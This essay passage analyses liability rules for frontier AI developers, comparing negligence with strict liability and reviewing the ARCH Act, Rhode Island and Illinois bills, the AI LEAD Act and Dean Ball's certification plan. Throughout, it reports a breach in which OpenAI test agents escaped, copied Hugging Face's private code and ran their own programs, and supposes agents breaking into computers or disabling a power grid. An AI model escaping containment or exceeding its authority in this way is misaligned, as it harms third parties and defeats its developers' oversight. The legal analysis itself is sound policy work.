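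The fifth factor, whether the activity suits its location, made sense for reservoirs and explosives, but a model can do damage thousands of miles from the computers that run it. Henson would drop this factor too. The nearest equivalent to an unsuitable location might be testing a model's hacking skills on computers that can reach the internet. But moving the test to properly isolated computers is a precaution, so this again becomes an argument about reasonable care.

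The last factor is whether the activity's dangers outweigh its value to the community. Henson expects a court to decide that the hospital software is worth the danger, because it helps to shorten hospital stays and works well for many patients. Frontier AI might benefit even more people. Weil's economic argument implies that these benefits shouldn't count against strict liability, because companies can pay for the damage a valuable activity causes, as blasting companies do. Under the Second Restatement, however, a judge would have to count AI's benefits in the developers' favor.

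Much therefore depends on how a court describes the activity. Posner observed that the legal test concerns the danger of an activity, not of a substance. "Testing hacking agents with reduced safeguards" sounds dangerous and unusual, but stronger safeguards would make it much safer. "Developing AI" is harder to make completely safe, but it includes much familiar and harmless work. Weil's description, training models above a very high computing threshold, falls between the two and is probably the most promising for a plaintiff.

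Henson proposes an additional factor for AI, whether its harms are impossible to foresee even with reasonable care. She compares AI to nuclear power in the 1940s, when Congress admitted it could not determine how atomic energy would affect society. Her proposal fits badly with the Third Restatement, which requires a foreseeable risk. If a developer could not have known that its work was dangerous, the threat of liability can't have influenced its decisions. Weil avoids this problem by treating the general danger as foreseeable even when the way a particular model will fail is not.

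Weil admits that courts may be reluctant to treat any kind of software development as abnormally dangerous, and he would prefer legislatures to act. A judge can announce the rule only after somebody is harmed, but under a statute developers would know their liability before deciding whether to release a model.

### The Future of Life Institute's ARCH Act

The most far-reaching proposal is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, a model bill that any state could adopt. It declares the development, training and release of frontier models to be abnormally dangerous, so a judge would not have to weigh the six factors. A developer would have to pay for all catastrophic harm its model caused, however careful it had been and even if someone had deliberately misused the model. The bill also goes beyond California's AB 316 by ruling out the defence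 that the model acted unexpectedly or contrary to its design.

Deaths and injuries count towards the bill's thresholds across all of one developer's models, so ten accidents within twelve months that each killed ten people would reach the threshold of 100 deaths. If an accident fell below the thresholds, for example by killing 90 people and destroying $900 million of property, the victims' families and the property owners would still have to prove negligence or a defect. Lost sales don't count towards the $1 billion threshold for property damage, so the earlier example, in which an agent destroyed $50 million of servers and cost other businesses $950 million in sales, would qualify only if the agent also disrupted critical infrastructure.

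The Institute put the threshold of 10²⁶ training operations in brackets, which invites each state to choose its own. Computing power is easy to measure but only a rough guide to danger, because better methods may later produce an equally capable model with less of it. The bill therefore also requires that the model be capable of causing catastrophic harm. A model that has already caused such harm clearly meets this requirement. Models built for a single narrow task are exempt.

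The definition of a developer also covers anyone who controls the company through day-to-day authority over building, testing or releasing models. It excludes passive investors and ordinary board members. It might include a chief executive who personally decides which models to release, who could then be liable alongside the company. If the Institute didn't intend that, it should change the wording.

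More than one company often works on a model. Suppose company A trains a model, company B retrains it with enough computing power to be a frontier developer itself, and the result causes a $3 billion disaster. Under joint and several liability, the victims could collect the whole $3 billion from A, which could then recover B's share. That share would depend on how much each company contributed to the harm. If B had gone bankrupt, A would bear the full cost. If B had made only a small change with little computing power, A could not recover anything from it under the bill.

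The bill has a separate clause for open-weight models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who downloads them can run and alter the model. A developer that releases them would be liable for five years for any reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from the model or models derived from it. Because the developer can't recall the copies, this liability gives it a strong reason to check for dangerous abilities before the release. The time limit makes the developer's liability more predictable, but the copies will still work after five years. It is unclear whether the bill's general rule, which has no time limit, would still apply then. The clause refers to a "high-capability AI model", a term the bill never defines.

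Cloud providers, universities, ordinary users and companies that only use or resell a model are exempt if they are independent of the developer. The Institute supports these exemptions because, it says, developers use contracts to push liability onto smaller businesses that have little ability to test or repair the model. The bill would make such contracts unenforceable and prevent developers from using their terms of service to limit claims or force victims into arbitration.

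The exemption covers only liability under the bill, so victims could still sue a careless user for negligence. But if a water company ignored a developer's warnings and let an agent run its treatment plant, the developer would have to pay for a resulting disaster and could seek a contribution under the bill only from other developers. By contrast, Porcaro's version might make the company hosting a model and the person using it jointly liable.

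State attorneys general could seek civil penalties of up to $5 million per violation, with no limit when the harm involves critical infrastructure. The bill doesn't cap victims' compensation or require developers to carry insurance. Victims of a $20 billion disaster would have a valid claim for $20 billion, but the developer might have far less.

#### The Hugging Face breach under the bill

Some parts of the bill fit the breach well. Hugging Face would not have to prove that OpenAI ignored its warnings, and OpenAI could not blame its agents. The bill also seems to cover harm from a model that a developer has used only internally, which American product liability generally does not cover.

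Hugging Face's claim would fail anyway, because the harm was too small. Nobody died or suffered a physical injury, and there is no sign of $1 billion in property damage. The only clause that could apply is the one on critical infrastructure, which also includes assets whose disruption would have a debilitating effect on a state's security, economy, public health or safety. A hub that many AI developers depend on might conceivably qualify. But although the agents copied private code and ran their own programs, they are not known to have disabled the hub, so a court would probably find no significant disruption.

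If the same agents had shut down a regional power grid instead, OpenAI would have been liable under the bill regardless of what it knew. The bill would therefore treat two escapes very differently even if the same mistakes led to both. This difference follows from the bill's focus on catastrophes, but it means that negligence law would govern the smaller accidents that might warn of one. Weil criticized Anthropic in 2024 for wanting liability only after a catastrophe, a criticism that also applies to this bill. He wants developers to pay extra for smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse.

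### Bills in Rhode Island and Congress

Two other proposals show how differently lawmakers use the term "strict liability".

| Bill | AI covered | When the developer pays despite taking care |
|---|---|---|
| ARCH Act (model bill, 2026) | Frontier models above 10²⁶ operations | The model causes catastrophic harm |
| Rhode Island H 5224 (2025) | Models above 10²⁶ operations that cost over $100 million to train, and some versions of them | The model harms a non-user by acting in a way that would be negligent, wrongful or criminal in a person |
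| AI LEAD Act (Congress, 2025) | Any AI system | The system was defective and unreasonably dangerous when sold or distributed |

In Rhode Island, Senator Victoria Gu sponsored S 358 and Representative Lauren Carson sponsored a parallel House bill, H 5224. What's Up Newp (2025) quotes Gu as saying that the legislation covers only accidents, in which an AI system does something harmful that its user never intended.

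The Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (H 5224, 2025) treats an AI developer rather like an employer who is liable for an employee. The court judges the AI system's behaviour and holds the developer liable for it. For example, a shop might ask an agent to find out a competitor's prices, and the agent might break into the competitor's computers. A person who did that would be committing a crime, so the developer would have to pay, even if it had trained the agent with great care.

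Many wrongs depend on a state of mind, and lawyers could dispute whether software has one. Under the bill, the court considers what a person who behaved in the same way would have been thinking. If that person would have intended the break-in, the court presumes that the agent did too, unless the evidence shows otherwise. The developer can't defend itself by arguing that AI systems have no mental states.

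The developer can defend itself by showing either that the system met the standard of care for a human doing the same job, or that the system merely performed worse than the user expected, without doing anything that would be wrongful in a person. If an AI system misses a tumour that a competent radiologist would also have missed, for example, its developer would not have to pay. The bill can therefore make even a careful developer liable, but only for system behaviour that would be wrongful in a person. Because it has no minimum amount of damage, the bill is more useful than the ARCH Act in ordinary accidents.

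The bill would also come closer to covering the Hugging Face breach. Hugging Face was not a user of the models, and a person who did what the agents did would probably have committed a crime. But the bill applies only if the user could not reasonably have anticipated the model's conduct, a condition meant for cases in which a customer is to blame. In its own test, OpenAI was arguably both developer and user. If it should have expected another escape after the warnings it had received, it might avoid strict liability. Hugging Face would then have to prove negligence, and the same warnings would help it do so. Adding a sentence to the bill about developers that use their own models would close this gap.

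The Rhode Island Business Coalition (2025) opposed the bill, arguing that a product may combine several models from different teams and that the original developer can see little or nothing of how another company uses its model. The bill partly meets this objection, because the developer isn't strictly liable if the user, or a company that modified the model, intended the model's conduct or could have anticipated it. But if nobody could have anticipated the conduct, the developer would have to pay for harm in a setting it may never have known about. Supporters of strict liability would answer that the injured person knew even less than the developer.

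In March 2025 a committee recommended holding the Senate bill for further study, according to BillTrack50. Carson introduced a revised version, H 8052, in February 2026. The Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026) removes the computing threshold and protects users as well as outsiders. It also turns the two defences into complete protection, even against claims under existing law. A careless developer could therefore defeat an ordinary negligence claim by showing that its model had behaved as well as a competent person would, which would leave some victims worse off than they are now. BillTrack50 reports that a committee recommended further study of this bill too, in March 2026.

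U.S. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the *AI LEAD Act* in September 2025. The bill would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue over them. It covers financial and reputational losses as well as injuries and property damage, so it would help some victims who can't recover under negligence law. According to Mondaq, it would also apply to harm from before it became law, provided that the victim sued afterwards.

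The bill's strict liability is narrower than it first appears. Someone who claims that a system was badly designed must prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care, and usually also identify a reasonable alternative design. A claim about missing warnings also requires proof of carelessness. A separate clause makes the developer liable for a defective and unreasonably dangerous system even if it took "all possible care", but the bill doesn't specify how this differs from a claim about bad design. If judges let victims bring design claims under this strict clause, few would use the one that requires proof of carelessness. Otherwise, the strict clause may cover little more than manufacturing defects, which are rare in AI models.

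The Act probably wouldn't have helped Hugging Face. Its strict liability clause applies to systems that were defective when the developer sold or distributed them, and OpenAI had never distributed the main model behind the attack. The bill also lists individuals and attorneys general as able to sue, but not companies, even though the title of its main section refers to harm to businesses.

The AI LEAD Act is with the Senate Judiciary Committee, according to PolicySoup. Senators Peter Welch and Angus King joined as sponsors in March 2026, and PolicyRisk listed no votes on the bill at the end of August. Even if it passes, many victims will still have to persuade a court that the developer should have been more careful.

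## The case for keeping negligence as the rule

Ramakrishnan, who teaches at Yale Law School, thinks victims should still have to prove negligence, although he would make it easier for them. His main reason is that frontier models can do so many different things. A company that makes software for reading X-rays can foresee most of the ways it might hurt someone, but the developer of a model that writes code, answers medical questions and handles customer complaints cannot. Under a general rule of strict liability, that developer would have to pay even for harms it could not foresee.

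### Misuse by other people

Suppose a model teaches a beginner enough programming to break into a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet and empty it. The theft would not have happened without the lessons, so a strict rule with no exceptions would make the developer repay the victim. Ramakrishnan thinks virtually every court would reject that result. He also imagines a university that carelessly retrains a model to diagnose rare diseases. If a patient gets the wrong diagnosis, the university may have to pay, but he sees no reason to hold the original developer liable unless it had grounds to distrust the university.

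Risks like these are also hard to insure. In O'Neil v Crane (2012), the California Supreme Court refused to hold manufacturers of non-defective parts liable for dangers in other companies' products used with them, partly because it doubted that the manufacturers could insure against unknown risks. The parts in that case were pumps and valves, and a general-purpose model has far more possible uses.

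Negligence law doesn't excuse developers from all responsibility for misuse. Some people in the industry think it should, but Ramakrishnan calls that view indefensible. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts now tend to excuse defendants who could not have foreseen the misuse, and developers will struggle to argue that they could not foresee dangers they have publicly warned about. Whether developers are liable may vary from state to state, as it has for gun manufacturers sued over mass shootings.

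A careless developer could also be liable for harm done with a model stolen from it. In 2008 Florida's highest court held that an organization keeping anthrax had a duty to guard against a thief using it to kill people. A developer that stores a dangerous model would presumably have a similar duty. Product liability wouldn't help the victims, because the developer never sold or distributed the stolen model.

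The stolen cryptocurrency example is a weak argument against the bills introduced so far. The ARCH Act covers only catastrophic harm, and the first Rhode Island bill exempts the developer if the user intended what the model did. The case is harder when a criminal uses a model to shut down a power grid, because the ARCH Act would make even a careful developer pay.

Ramakrishnan considers a narrower rule that would apply strict liability only to harm from abnormally dangerous abilities. Courts have usually applied strict liability for abnormal danger to people who use dangerous things, not to those who sell them. A legislature could change this, but it would have to decide which abilities count. Attacking a power grid without human help presumably would, finding flaws in complicated code might, and finding flaws in simple code probably wouldn't. These abilities differ mainly in how much risk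 they create, which courts already consider in negligence cases. The ARCH Act avoids much of this difficulty by relying mainly on the amount of harm done, which is easier to measure.

The bill doesn't address his other objection, that the same ability can help defenders. If a model can find flaws in software, companies can use it to repair their own systems. Suppose that releasing one enables attacks that do $1 billion of damage but prevents attacks that would have done $3 billion. The public is $2 billion better off, but the developer owes $1 billion and gets no credit for the attacks the release prevented. Nobody yet knows whether AI will help attackers or defenders more, as he acknowledges.

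### Benefits that developers cannot charge for

In the earlier example, a careful developer could earn $60 million by releasing a model that would still cause $80 million of expected harm. Suppose the release would also give outsiders $100 million of benefits that the developer can't charge for, perhaps because researchers use the model to find a treatment that helps people who have never paid for AI.

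| | Developer under negligence | Developer under strict liability | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings | $60 million | $60 million | $60 million |
| Benefits to outsiders | None | None | $100 million |
| Cost of reasonable care | −$10 million | −$10 million | −$10 million |
| Remaining expected harm | None | −$80 million | −$80 million |
| Result | $50 million gain | $30 million loss | $70 million gain |

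Society would gain $70 million from the release, but a developer facing strict liability would still not go ahead. Under negligence it would, because it ignores both the remaining harm and the benefits to outsiders, which roughly cancel out here. If outsiders gained less than $30 million, the release would leave society worse off and strict liability would give the better result.

The better rule therefore depends partly on how much of AI's value goes to people who don't pay for it. Ramakrishnan expects the amount to be large, as it was for computers and the internet, but he doesn't estimate it. His main historical example is vaccines. He thinks liability, including strict product liability, probably drove some off the market or reduced their production.

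Weil replies that the government should pay for these benefits directly, through grants, tax credits or prizes, and still charge developers for the harm. In the example, a payment of $100 million would turn the developer's $30 million loss into a $70 million profit, which equals society's gain. He describes excusing developers from paying for part of the harm as a "poorly targeted implicit subsidy". The example supports him, because under negligence the developer saves $80 million whether outsiders gain $100 million or nothing, and would save even more if the model were more dangerous.

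Ramakrishnan doubts that any government could work out the right payments for a technology with so many unpredictable uses. He also points out that a subsidy for releasing a model doesn't affect the many smaller decisions about what the model will do.

Suppose answering questions about safe doses of a common medicine earns a developer $1 million and is worth another $10 million to users. It also leads to $4 million of expected harm, because a few people use the answers to hurt themselves. Under strict liability the developer loses $3 million by answering, so it trains the model to refuse, even though the answers do more good than harm. A grant for releasing the model wouldn't change this, since the developer would get it whether or not the model answered. Only a payment for those answers would, and no government is likely to set a price for every kind of answer.

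This is a good argument against strict liability for everyday harm. It is weaker against a rule limited to catastrophes, which would not make a developer liable for an isolated overdose. The ARCH Act is a partial exception because it adds up deaths over twelve months, so a medical chatbot with hundreds of millions of users could conceivably reach the threshold of 100 deaths through separate cases. If the Future of Life Institute wants to avoid making chatbots too cautious, it should have the Act count only deaths from a single event or a common failure.

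Negligence can also make developers too cautious, because lawsuits are expensive and juries make mistakes. Ramakrishnan accepts this and suggests that judges dismiss many misuse claims early, for example by ruling that the developer owed no duty of care. That would protect useful models, but some people with good claims would never reach a jury.

### Releasing a model that nobody can make safe

In a July 2026 manuscript quoted by Ramakrishnan, Weil repeats that negligence law rarely applies to the decision to release a model, and concludes that negligence law "has no purchase" when no reasonable precaution would have prevented the harm.

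Ramakrishnan answers that releasing a model with a serious danger that nobody can remove may itself be careless. In Lance v Wyeth (2014), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that a drug company can be negligent simply for selling a drug that is too harmful for anyone to use. He also looked for AI developers that had argued in their defence that they couldn't have predicted or prevented their model's dangerous behaviour, and found none. Developers instead claimed to have taken reasonable precautions. A developer that told a jury it had released a model it couldn't control would risk punitive damages.

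This deals with the worst releases, but the model in the example is useful, unlike a drug that nobody should take, and its developer has taken every precaution worth its cost. If outsiders gain little from the model, society would still be better off without it, but a jury would struggle to establish that. Weil's point therefore still applies to models whose value falls slightly short of justifying their risk.

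### Proving what caused the harm

Weil also argues that victims will struggle to prove causation. Even if a developer carelessly skipped a safety test, it is hard to show that the test would have prevented the injury when nobody fully understands how the model works.

According to Ramakrishnan, courts often relax this requirement once they find that the defendant was careless. In Gardner v National Bulk Carriers (1962), a ship's captain learned that a crew member was missing and chose not to go back for him. The man had last been seen more than five hours earlier, so nobody could show that a search would have saved him. A federal appeals court still ordered the shipowner to pay full damages. In 1998, another federal appeals court allowed causation to be inferred when a careless act raised the chance of a particular kind of accident and that kind of accident then happened. Hugging Face could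 use similar reasoning against the argument that OpenAI's agents would have escaped even if the company had taken more care.

He suggests that strict liability could even hurt some victims. If it is unclear whether a criminal used a particular model in a cyberattack, strong evidence of the developer's carelessness may persuade a judge to let the jury decide a case that the judge might otherwise dismiss. He admits this is speculative. When everyone agrees which model did the damage, as with Hugging Face, strict liability makes the victim's case easier, because the victim doesn't have to connect the damage to any particular mistake.

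### Whether developers look for dangers

A developer's safety tests can give victims evidence against it, just as a utility's record of near misses can. A commenter on *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* argued that this makes negligence a bad rule for AI, because a developer may prefer not to know about a risk. Under strict liability, the developer would have to pay for the harm whether or not it knew about the risk.

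Suppose there is a one in ten chance that a model has a hidden flaw that would do $50 million of harm. A $1 million test would reveal the flaw, and fixing it would cost $5 million. Without the test, the expected harm is $5 million. With the test, the developer expects to spend $1.5 million on testing and any repair. Under strict liability, the test saves the developer $3.5 million on average.

Under negligence, the test's value to the developer depends on whether a court would consider it careless to skip the test. If the test is standard practice, skipping it is probably careless, so the developer has the same reason to run it as under strict liability. But if the test is new and no court would expect it, the developer can skip it and owe nothing. Running the test would cost the developer $1.5 million on average and wouldn't reduce the damages it owes. The commenter is therefore right about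 new tests, which matter a great deal in a field with no settled standard for good testing.

Ramakrishnan accepts that negligence can discourage testing but thinks strict liability has a different problem. When victims don't have to prove carelessness, the main remaining dispute is whether the model caused the harm, so evidence of causation costs the developer more. Suppose an accident does $50 million of damage and the developer's records raise the victims' chance of proving causation from 50% to 90%. Under strict liability, those records add $20 million to the developer's expected damages. If the victims also had to prove carelessness and had an even chance of doing so, the records would add $10 million.

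| What the developer's records show | Effect under negligence | Effect under strict liability |
|---|---|---|
| It tested carefully | Helps its defence | Helps only against punitive damages |
| It knew of a danger and released the model anyway | Helps prove carelessness and may lead to punitive damages | Makes punitive damages more likely, but it is liable anyway |
| Its model caused the harm | Hurts if the victim can also prove carelessness | Hurts more, because the victim needs to prove little else |

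A developer can also avoid creating such records through the way it releases a model. When customers use the model on the developer's own servers, the developer can keep logs that may later connect the model to a cyberattack. Publishing the weights is riskier, and it also makes misuse harder to trace because there may be no logs. Developers may be tempted to avoid records this way under either rule, but under negligence a court could find that publishing the weights was itself careless.

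Strict liability probably does more to encourage new safety tests, while negligence probably does more to encourage developers to keep evidence that connects their models to harm. For catastrophes, encouraging new tests seems more important. Investigators would work much harder to trace a disaster that killed hundreds of people than to trace a single theft, so a developer could not count on missing logs to protect it from liability.

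Another advantage of negligence is that victims have to investigate what the developer did wrong. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, alleges that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety tests into one week to launch a model a day before Google launched a competitor. OpenAI says it tested the model thoroughly. Allegations like this can damage a company's reputation and alert regulators, and Ramakrishnan cites research in which lawsuits helped lead to car recalls. He gives this advantage little weight because victims seeking punitive damages would look for such evidence under strict liability too.

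### A wider duty of care

Ramakrishnan would also change negligence law. The duty to avoid financial and emotional harm is so narrow that the customer defrauded by an AI sales agent has no claim against its developer, and a child left severely distressed by a chatbot's sexual messages may not have one either.

Making developers responsible for all such harm would go too far. Some users grieved when OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model in 2025, but few people would want a company to owe damages for retiring a chatbot. He proposes a duty to take reasonable care not to release AI agents that do things that would be crimes or serious deliberate wrongs if a human did them, such as fraud. Retiring a popular model would not breach this duty.

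This resembles the Rhode Island bill, which also compares an AI system's behaviour with a person's, but under this proposal a developer could defend itself by showing that it had been careful. The proposal has some support in existing law. In Moore Charitable Foundation v PJT Partners (2023), New York's highest court allowed a fraud victim to sue an investment bank for carelessly supervising the employee responsible, even though the loss was purely financial. The bank knew or should have known that the employee might commit fraud. Ramakrishnan argues that developers are even more closely connected to their agents than employers are to their staff, because developers made the agents. Many developers have also promised governments that they will guard against this kind of behaviour.

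One of his examples closely resembles the Hugging Face breach. A model repeatedly enters a company's database without destroying anything, and the company must spend heavily to investigate and protect itself. He suggests a court could borrow the ban on unauthorized access from the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and make it part of the developer's duty of care. Hugging Face could then recover its costs without proving that OpenAI intended the break-in, but it would still have to show that OpenAI was careless.

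### A rule for obvious malfunctions

His second proposal would make negligence easier to prove. Courts already let juries infer negligence from some accidents that rarely happen without it, a rule called *res ipsa loquitur*, or "the thing speaks for itself". Ramakrishnan would extend the rule to AI models that clearly malfunction, such as a chatbot that encourages a user to kill himself. Once the victim proved the malfunction, the jury could find the developer negligent without further evidence of what the developer did wrong. The victim would still have to prove causation and damage.

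Courts would need to decide what counts as a malfunction. They could ask whether the model did something that would be a crime or a deliberate wrong if a person did it, whether it broke a clear expectation about safety, or whether it acted against the developer's specific intentions. The Hugging Face breach would probably qualify under any of these tests, since a person who did the same would have committed a crime and OpenAI had meant to keep its agents off the internet.

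The proposal would help victims who can't find an expert witness. Many specialists outside the leading AI companies used to work for them, and some may still own shares. Others depend on the companies for access to models. Even METR, which investigated the breach, employs former OpenAI and Google DeepMind staff. A plaintiff with plenty of internal documents may still struggle to find someone willing to explain them to a jury.

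How close this comes to strict liability depends on the version. In the milder version, the jury may infer carelessness but doesn't have to. Ramakrishnan also describes a stronger version in which the developer must prove that it took reasonable care, so it loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. Under strict liability, the developer would lose even if everyone agreed that it had been careful.

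In practice, the gap between the malfunction rule and strict liability could be small. He says a developer would keep a "meaningful (albeit small)" chance of persuading the jury. Suppose that all $80 million of remaining harm in the running example comes from malfunctions, and that juries make even careful developers pay four times out of five. The developer's expected damages would be $64 million, so it would lose $14 million by releasing the model. The malfunction rule would stop the same release that strict liability stops, even though the release would bring outsiders $100 million in benefits. The developer would go ahead only if careful developers had to pay less than five times out of eight.

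The proposal remains far from strict liability in cases of misuse. If a model teaches someone to program and that person becomes a thief, the model has not malfunctioned, so the victim would have to prove carelessness in the ordinary way. Ramakrishnan is also open to strict product liability for the most blatant malfunctions, because they are such strong evidence of carelessness that the rule would hold few careful developers liable. He therefore disagrees with Weil most about models that work as intended but help someone do harm.

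### Rules before anyone is harmed

Ramakrishnan thinks that neither liability rule would be enough. Both can discourage developers from investigating dangers, and the public relies heavily on developers to discover what their models might do, because they have most of the expertise. Neither rule gives developers enough reason to avoid harm too large for them to pay for, a problem he considers worse under strict liability.

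He suggests that legislatures could reduce the problem with additional penalties. A developer could owe extra damages if it had not made reasonable efforts to discover and disclose the harm it caused, or if it had not hired independent investigators. In the second case, its directors could also have to pay personally after a catastrophe. Similar penalties could apply if a developer had not used a precaution that a comparable company already used and that might have prevented the disaster. But he doubts that these penalties would fully overcome the temptation not to look. He wants the law to require developers to investigate and reduce risks, and to give independent experts or officials the power to check their work before anyone is harmed.

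This is partly a change of mind. In September 2024 he argued in The Wall Street Journal that tort law was the best way to regulate AI, and that detailed regulation might be premature because highly dangerous abilities had not yet appeared. He now says they are appearing. But earlier in 2024 he and his co-authors had written that they would probably choose regulation over tort law if they could have only one.

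Van der Merwe and colleagues gave reasons for that preference. Lawsuits can take years, and most end in settlements that create no precedent. Tort law also does little about harm such as election interference, which may not injure anyone or damage any property. But they wanted to keep tort law as a supplement, because regulators can fall behind the technology or come under the influence of the companies they supervise. Under their approach, following every regulation would not necessarily protect a developer from a lawsuit.

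Weil would reverse these priorities, making liability the main tool and using regulation to fill the gaps. He argues that regulators know less about frontier models than developers do, so they will make some rules too strict and others too weak. A developer that expects to pay for accidents will probably take obviously worthwhile precautions without a rule requiring them. Regulation can make companies follow known safety practices, but it is bad at making them discover new ones. Because nobody knows how to make extremely capable models safe, he thinks no rules short of a worldwide ban on building them could guarantee safety.

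He has a good point about discovery, but a regulator can prevent some accidents without knowing how to make every model safe. It could require a developer to stop a test after a serious security alert, or send inspectors to check that monitoring is switched on. OpenAI had guardrails that would have detected the Hugging Face attack but did not use them in the test, even though negligence law already gave it a reason to be careful. The threat of strict liability might have made OpenAI more cautious, but only if it expected a victim to sue, and Hugging Face indicated that it would not.

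## The case for limiting developers' liability

Some people who want outsiders to check developers' work before anyone is harmed would protect developers from lawsuits in return. Dean Ball, a policy researcher, makes the fullest case for this bargain in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He accepts that a developer should be liable if its model escapes from a test and starts defrauding strangers, but he objects to making developers pay when customers misuse their models.

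Ball's main argument is that AI is becoming a platform, like electricity or the telephone network, on which most other activity will depend. If a fraudster cheats thousands of people by phone, the victims can't sue the phone company. A power company may have to pay when a neglected line starts a fire, but not when a customer uses its electricity to commit a crime. Ball thinks that if companies that provide platforms had to pay for misuse, they would in effect be paying for harms from across society, which no company could afford.

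Ball thinks AI is even harder for courts to deal with, because negligence depends partly on what the defendant could foresee. He imagines a world of apes in which someone finds a spring whose water gives apes human intelligence, and starts selling the water. Since intelligence plays a part in everything people do, the seller could foresee almost any crime, but Ball doesn't think the seller should be liable for all of them.

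Negligence law wouldn't make the seller liable for all of the crimes, because a victim would also have to show that the seller failed to take reasonable care, for example by selling the water to someone who had just announced a plan to poison a town. The story is a good argument against strict liability for misuse, but Ball also uses it against negligence.

Ball also distrusts the people who would apply the rule. Judges and juries with no expertise in AI would write the first standards, shaped by the facts of whichever cases happened to reach trial. Victims tend to sue the defendant with the most money, who may not be most at fault. His example is Manus, an agent that a Chinese startup built using models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If a company's use of Manus injured somebody, Anthropic would be the easiest target. He fears that one bad ruling could set American developers back by months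 in their competition with China.

Ball thinks any liability rule for open-weight models would turn into strict liability in practice. A developer can always protect a model better by keeping the weights private, so a jury could always find a precaution that the developer had left out. A court applying the Hand test properly would count the lost benefits of open release as part of the burden of that precaution, but a jury might give them little weight after a disaster. Ball doesn't make the same claim about models that developers keep on their own servers.

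### How much protection other platforms have

A developer that keeps its model on its own servers can read requests and refuse them, whereas a power company can't tell whether a customer is using its electricity to commit fraud. Ball himself lists monitoring for illicit requests among the tasks for which only the developer can take primary responsibility. His comparison of developers to power companies is more accurate for a developer that has published a model's weights, because it can no longer see what users do, but that developer chose to give up control.

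The internet is a better example for him. Section 230, a 1996 federal law, protects websites from most liability for what their users post. In 2023 the Supreme Court refused to hold Twitter liable for aiding a terrorist attack merely because the Islamic State had used its service. The Court compared social media to phones and email. But that case was about knowingly helping a crime, not carelessness.

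Platforms can still be liable for their own designs. After a fatal high-speed crash, parents sued the company behind Snapchat over a feature that displayed how fast the user was moving. An appeals court decided in 2021 only that Section 230 did not block the claim, though Ball describes the result as a finding of liability in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. A developer whose model gives a criminal dangerous help would similarly have trouble claiming that it merely carried other people's messages, since its own model wrote the answer.

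The newsletter also lists Covid vaccines and SpaceX's rocket launches as innovations for which the law waived liability. But people injured by a Covid vaccine can apply to a government fund, and American launch companies must show that they can pay injured bystanders, usually by buying insurance. Ball reports that the federal programme for injuries from routine vaccines delivers an estimated 85% of its money to victims, compared with about half in tort cases. That is a good reason to replace lawsuits with a compensation fund, but his proposal doesn't include one.

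### Certification in exchange for protection

Under Ball's plan, a government commission would license several private bodies to set safety and security standards. A developer could sign up with one of them or stay under existing law. The private body would audit the developer every year, and while the developer stayed certified, nobody could sue it in tort over a customer's misuse of its models. The developer would lose this protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

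Ball prefers competing private bodies to a government regulator partly because professions threatened by AI, such as lawyers and doctors, could lobby a single regulator to hold the technology back. He also thinks government agencies adopt new technology too slowly and often lack money. Developers might, however, all choose the most lenient body. To prevent this, the commission could revoke a negligent body's licence, which would remove the protection from every developer that body had certified. A developer would therefore have a reason to avoid a body that was lax with its competitors. But if one body had certified most of the industry, the commission might hesitate to punish so many companies for one company's failure.

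The plan would not have protected OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach, because OpenAI was running the models itself. Ball also suggests that legislatures could limit the protection to smaller accidents, such as those that cause less than $500 million of damage. Above that limit, the developer might get no protection, or only a presumption that it had taken reasonable care, which victims could try to disprove.

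The main drawback of any such shield is that it removes the financial reason to do more than the standard requires. Suppose a certified developer discovers a new way for criminals to get around its safeguards, and its private body hasn't heard of it yet. A repair would cost $2 million and prevent $10 million of expected harm. Under negligence law, skipping the repair would be careless, so the developer has a reason to make it. Under Ball's plan, the developer can skip it and owe nothing, unless a court finds that grossly negligent.

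A good private body would soon add the repair to its standard, perhaps years before a court could rule on it. Annual audits would also catch some failures that never lead to a lawsuit. The plan could therefore improve on negligence law for precautions that experts already know. It would do worse for dangers that only the developer has noticed, which are common when a technology changes this quickly.

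An early version of California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, followed a similar plan and would have given certified developers a defence against claims for injury and property damage. Connecticut's legislature passed a bill in 2026 to test a voluntary system of independent bodies that assess AI, according to Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*

### Illinois SB 3444

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill known as SB 3444, offered much broader protection and required less in return. A frontier developer could avoid liability for a catastrophe it had carelessly caused if it had published certain safety documents. The bill covered companies that had trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations or more than $100 million of computing.

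The protection applies to "critical harm", which means the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage. The model must have caused or materially enabled the harm, either through someone making or using a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or through the model acting without meaningful human intervention and doing something that would be a crime if a person did it.

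To qualify, the developer must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. It must have published a safety protocol and followed it before releasing the model, and published a summary of its test results at release. The protocol must describe the developer's tests, the thresholds at which it considers a model dangerous, its safeguards and its cybersecurity.

These conditions are weak. The developer chooses its own tests and thresholds and can redact trade secrets. It must disclose whether it uses outside testers, but it doesn't have to use any. It can skip both documents if it doesn't reasonably foresee any material difference between the new model and one it has already evaluated. It has to follow the protocol only until release, so it could neglect monitoring afterwards and keep its protection, as long as it wasn't reckless.

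Suppose a developer's staff receive an alert that a newly released agent is probing power companies' computers. They decide the probing is harmless, although a reasonable team would have shut the agent down. The agent then disables a regional grid, and the blackout kills 120 people and does $2 billion of damage. Under negligence law, the victims' families and the property owners could recover compensation from the developer. Under SB 3444, they would get nothing from the developer, because its staff misjudged the risk instead of consciously disregarding it. The families and owners would have to rely on their own insurance or find somebody else to sue, such as a power company with poor security.

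If the blackout had instead killed 90 people, seriously injured no one else and done $900 million of damage, the bill would not apply and the developer would have to pay. A careless developer could therefore owe hundreds of millions of dollars for one disaster and nothing for a larger one. The ARCH Act, by contrast, uses similar thresholds to make even careful developers pay once the harm is large enough.

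The table shows whether victims could recover from a developer that had met all the conditions for protection.

| Developer's conduct | Negligence law | Ball's plan (misuse by a customer) | SB 3444 (critical harm) |
|---|---|---|---|
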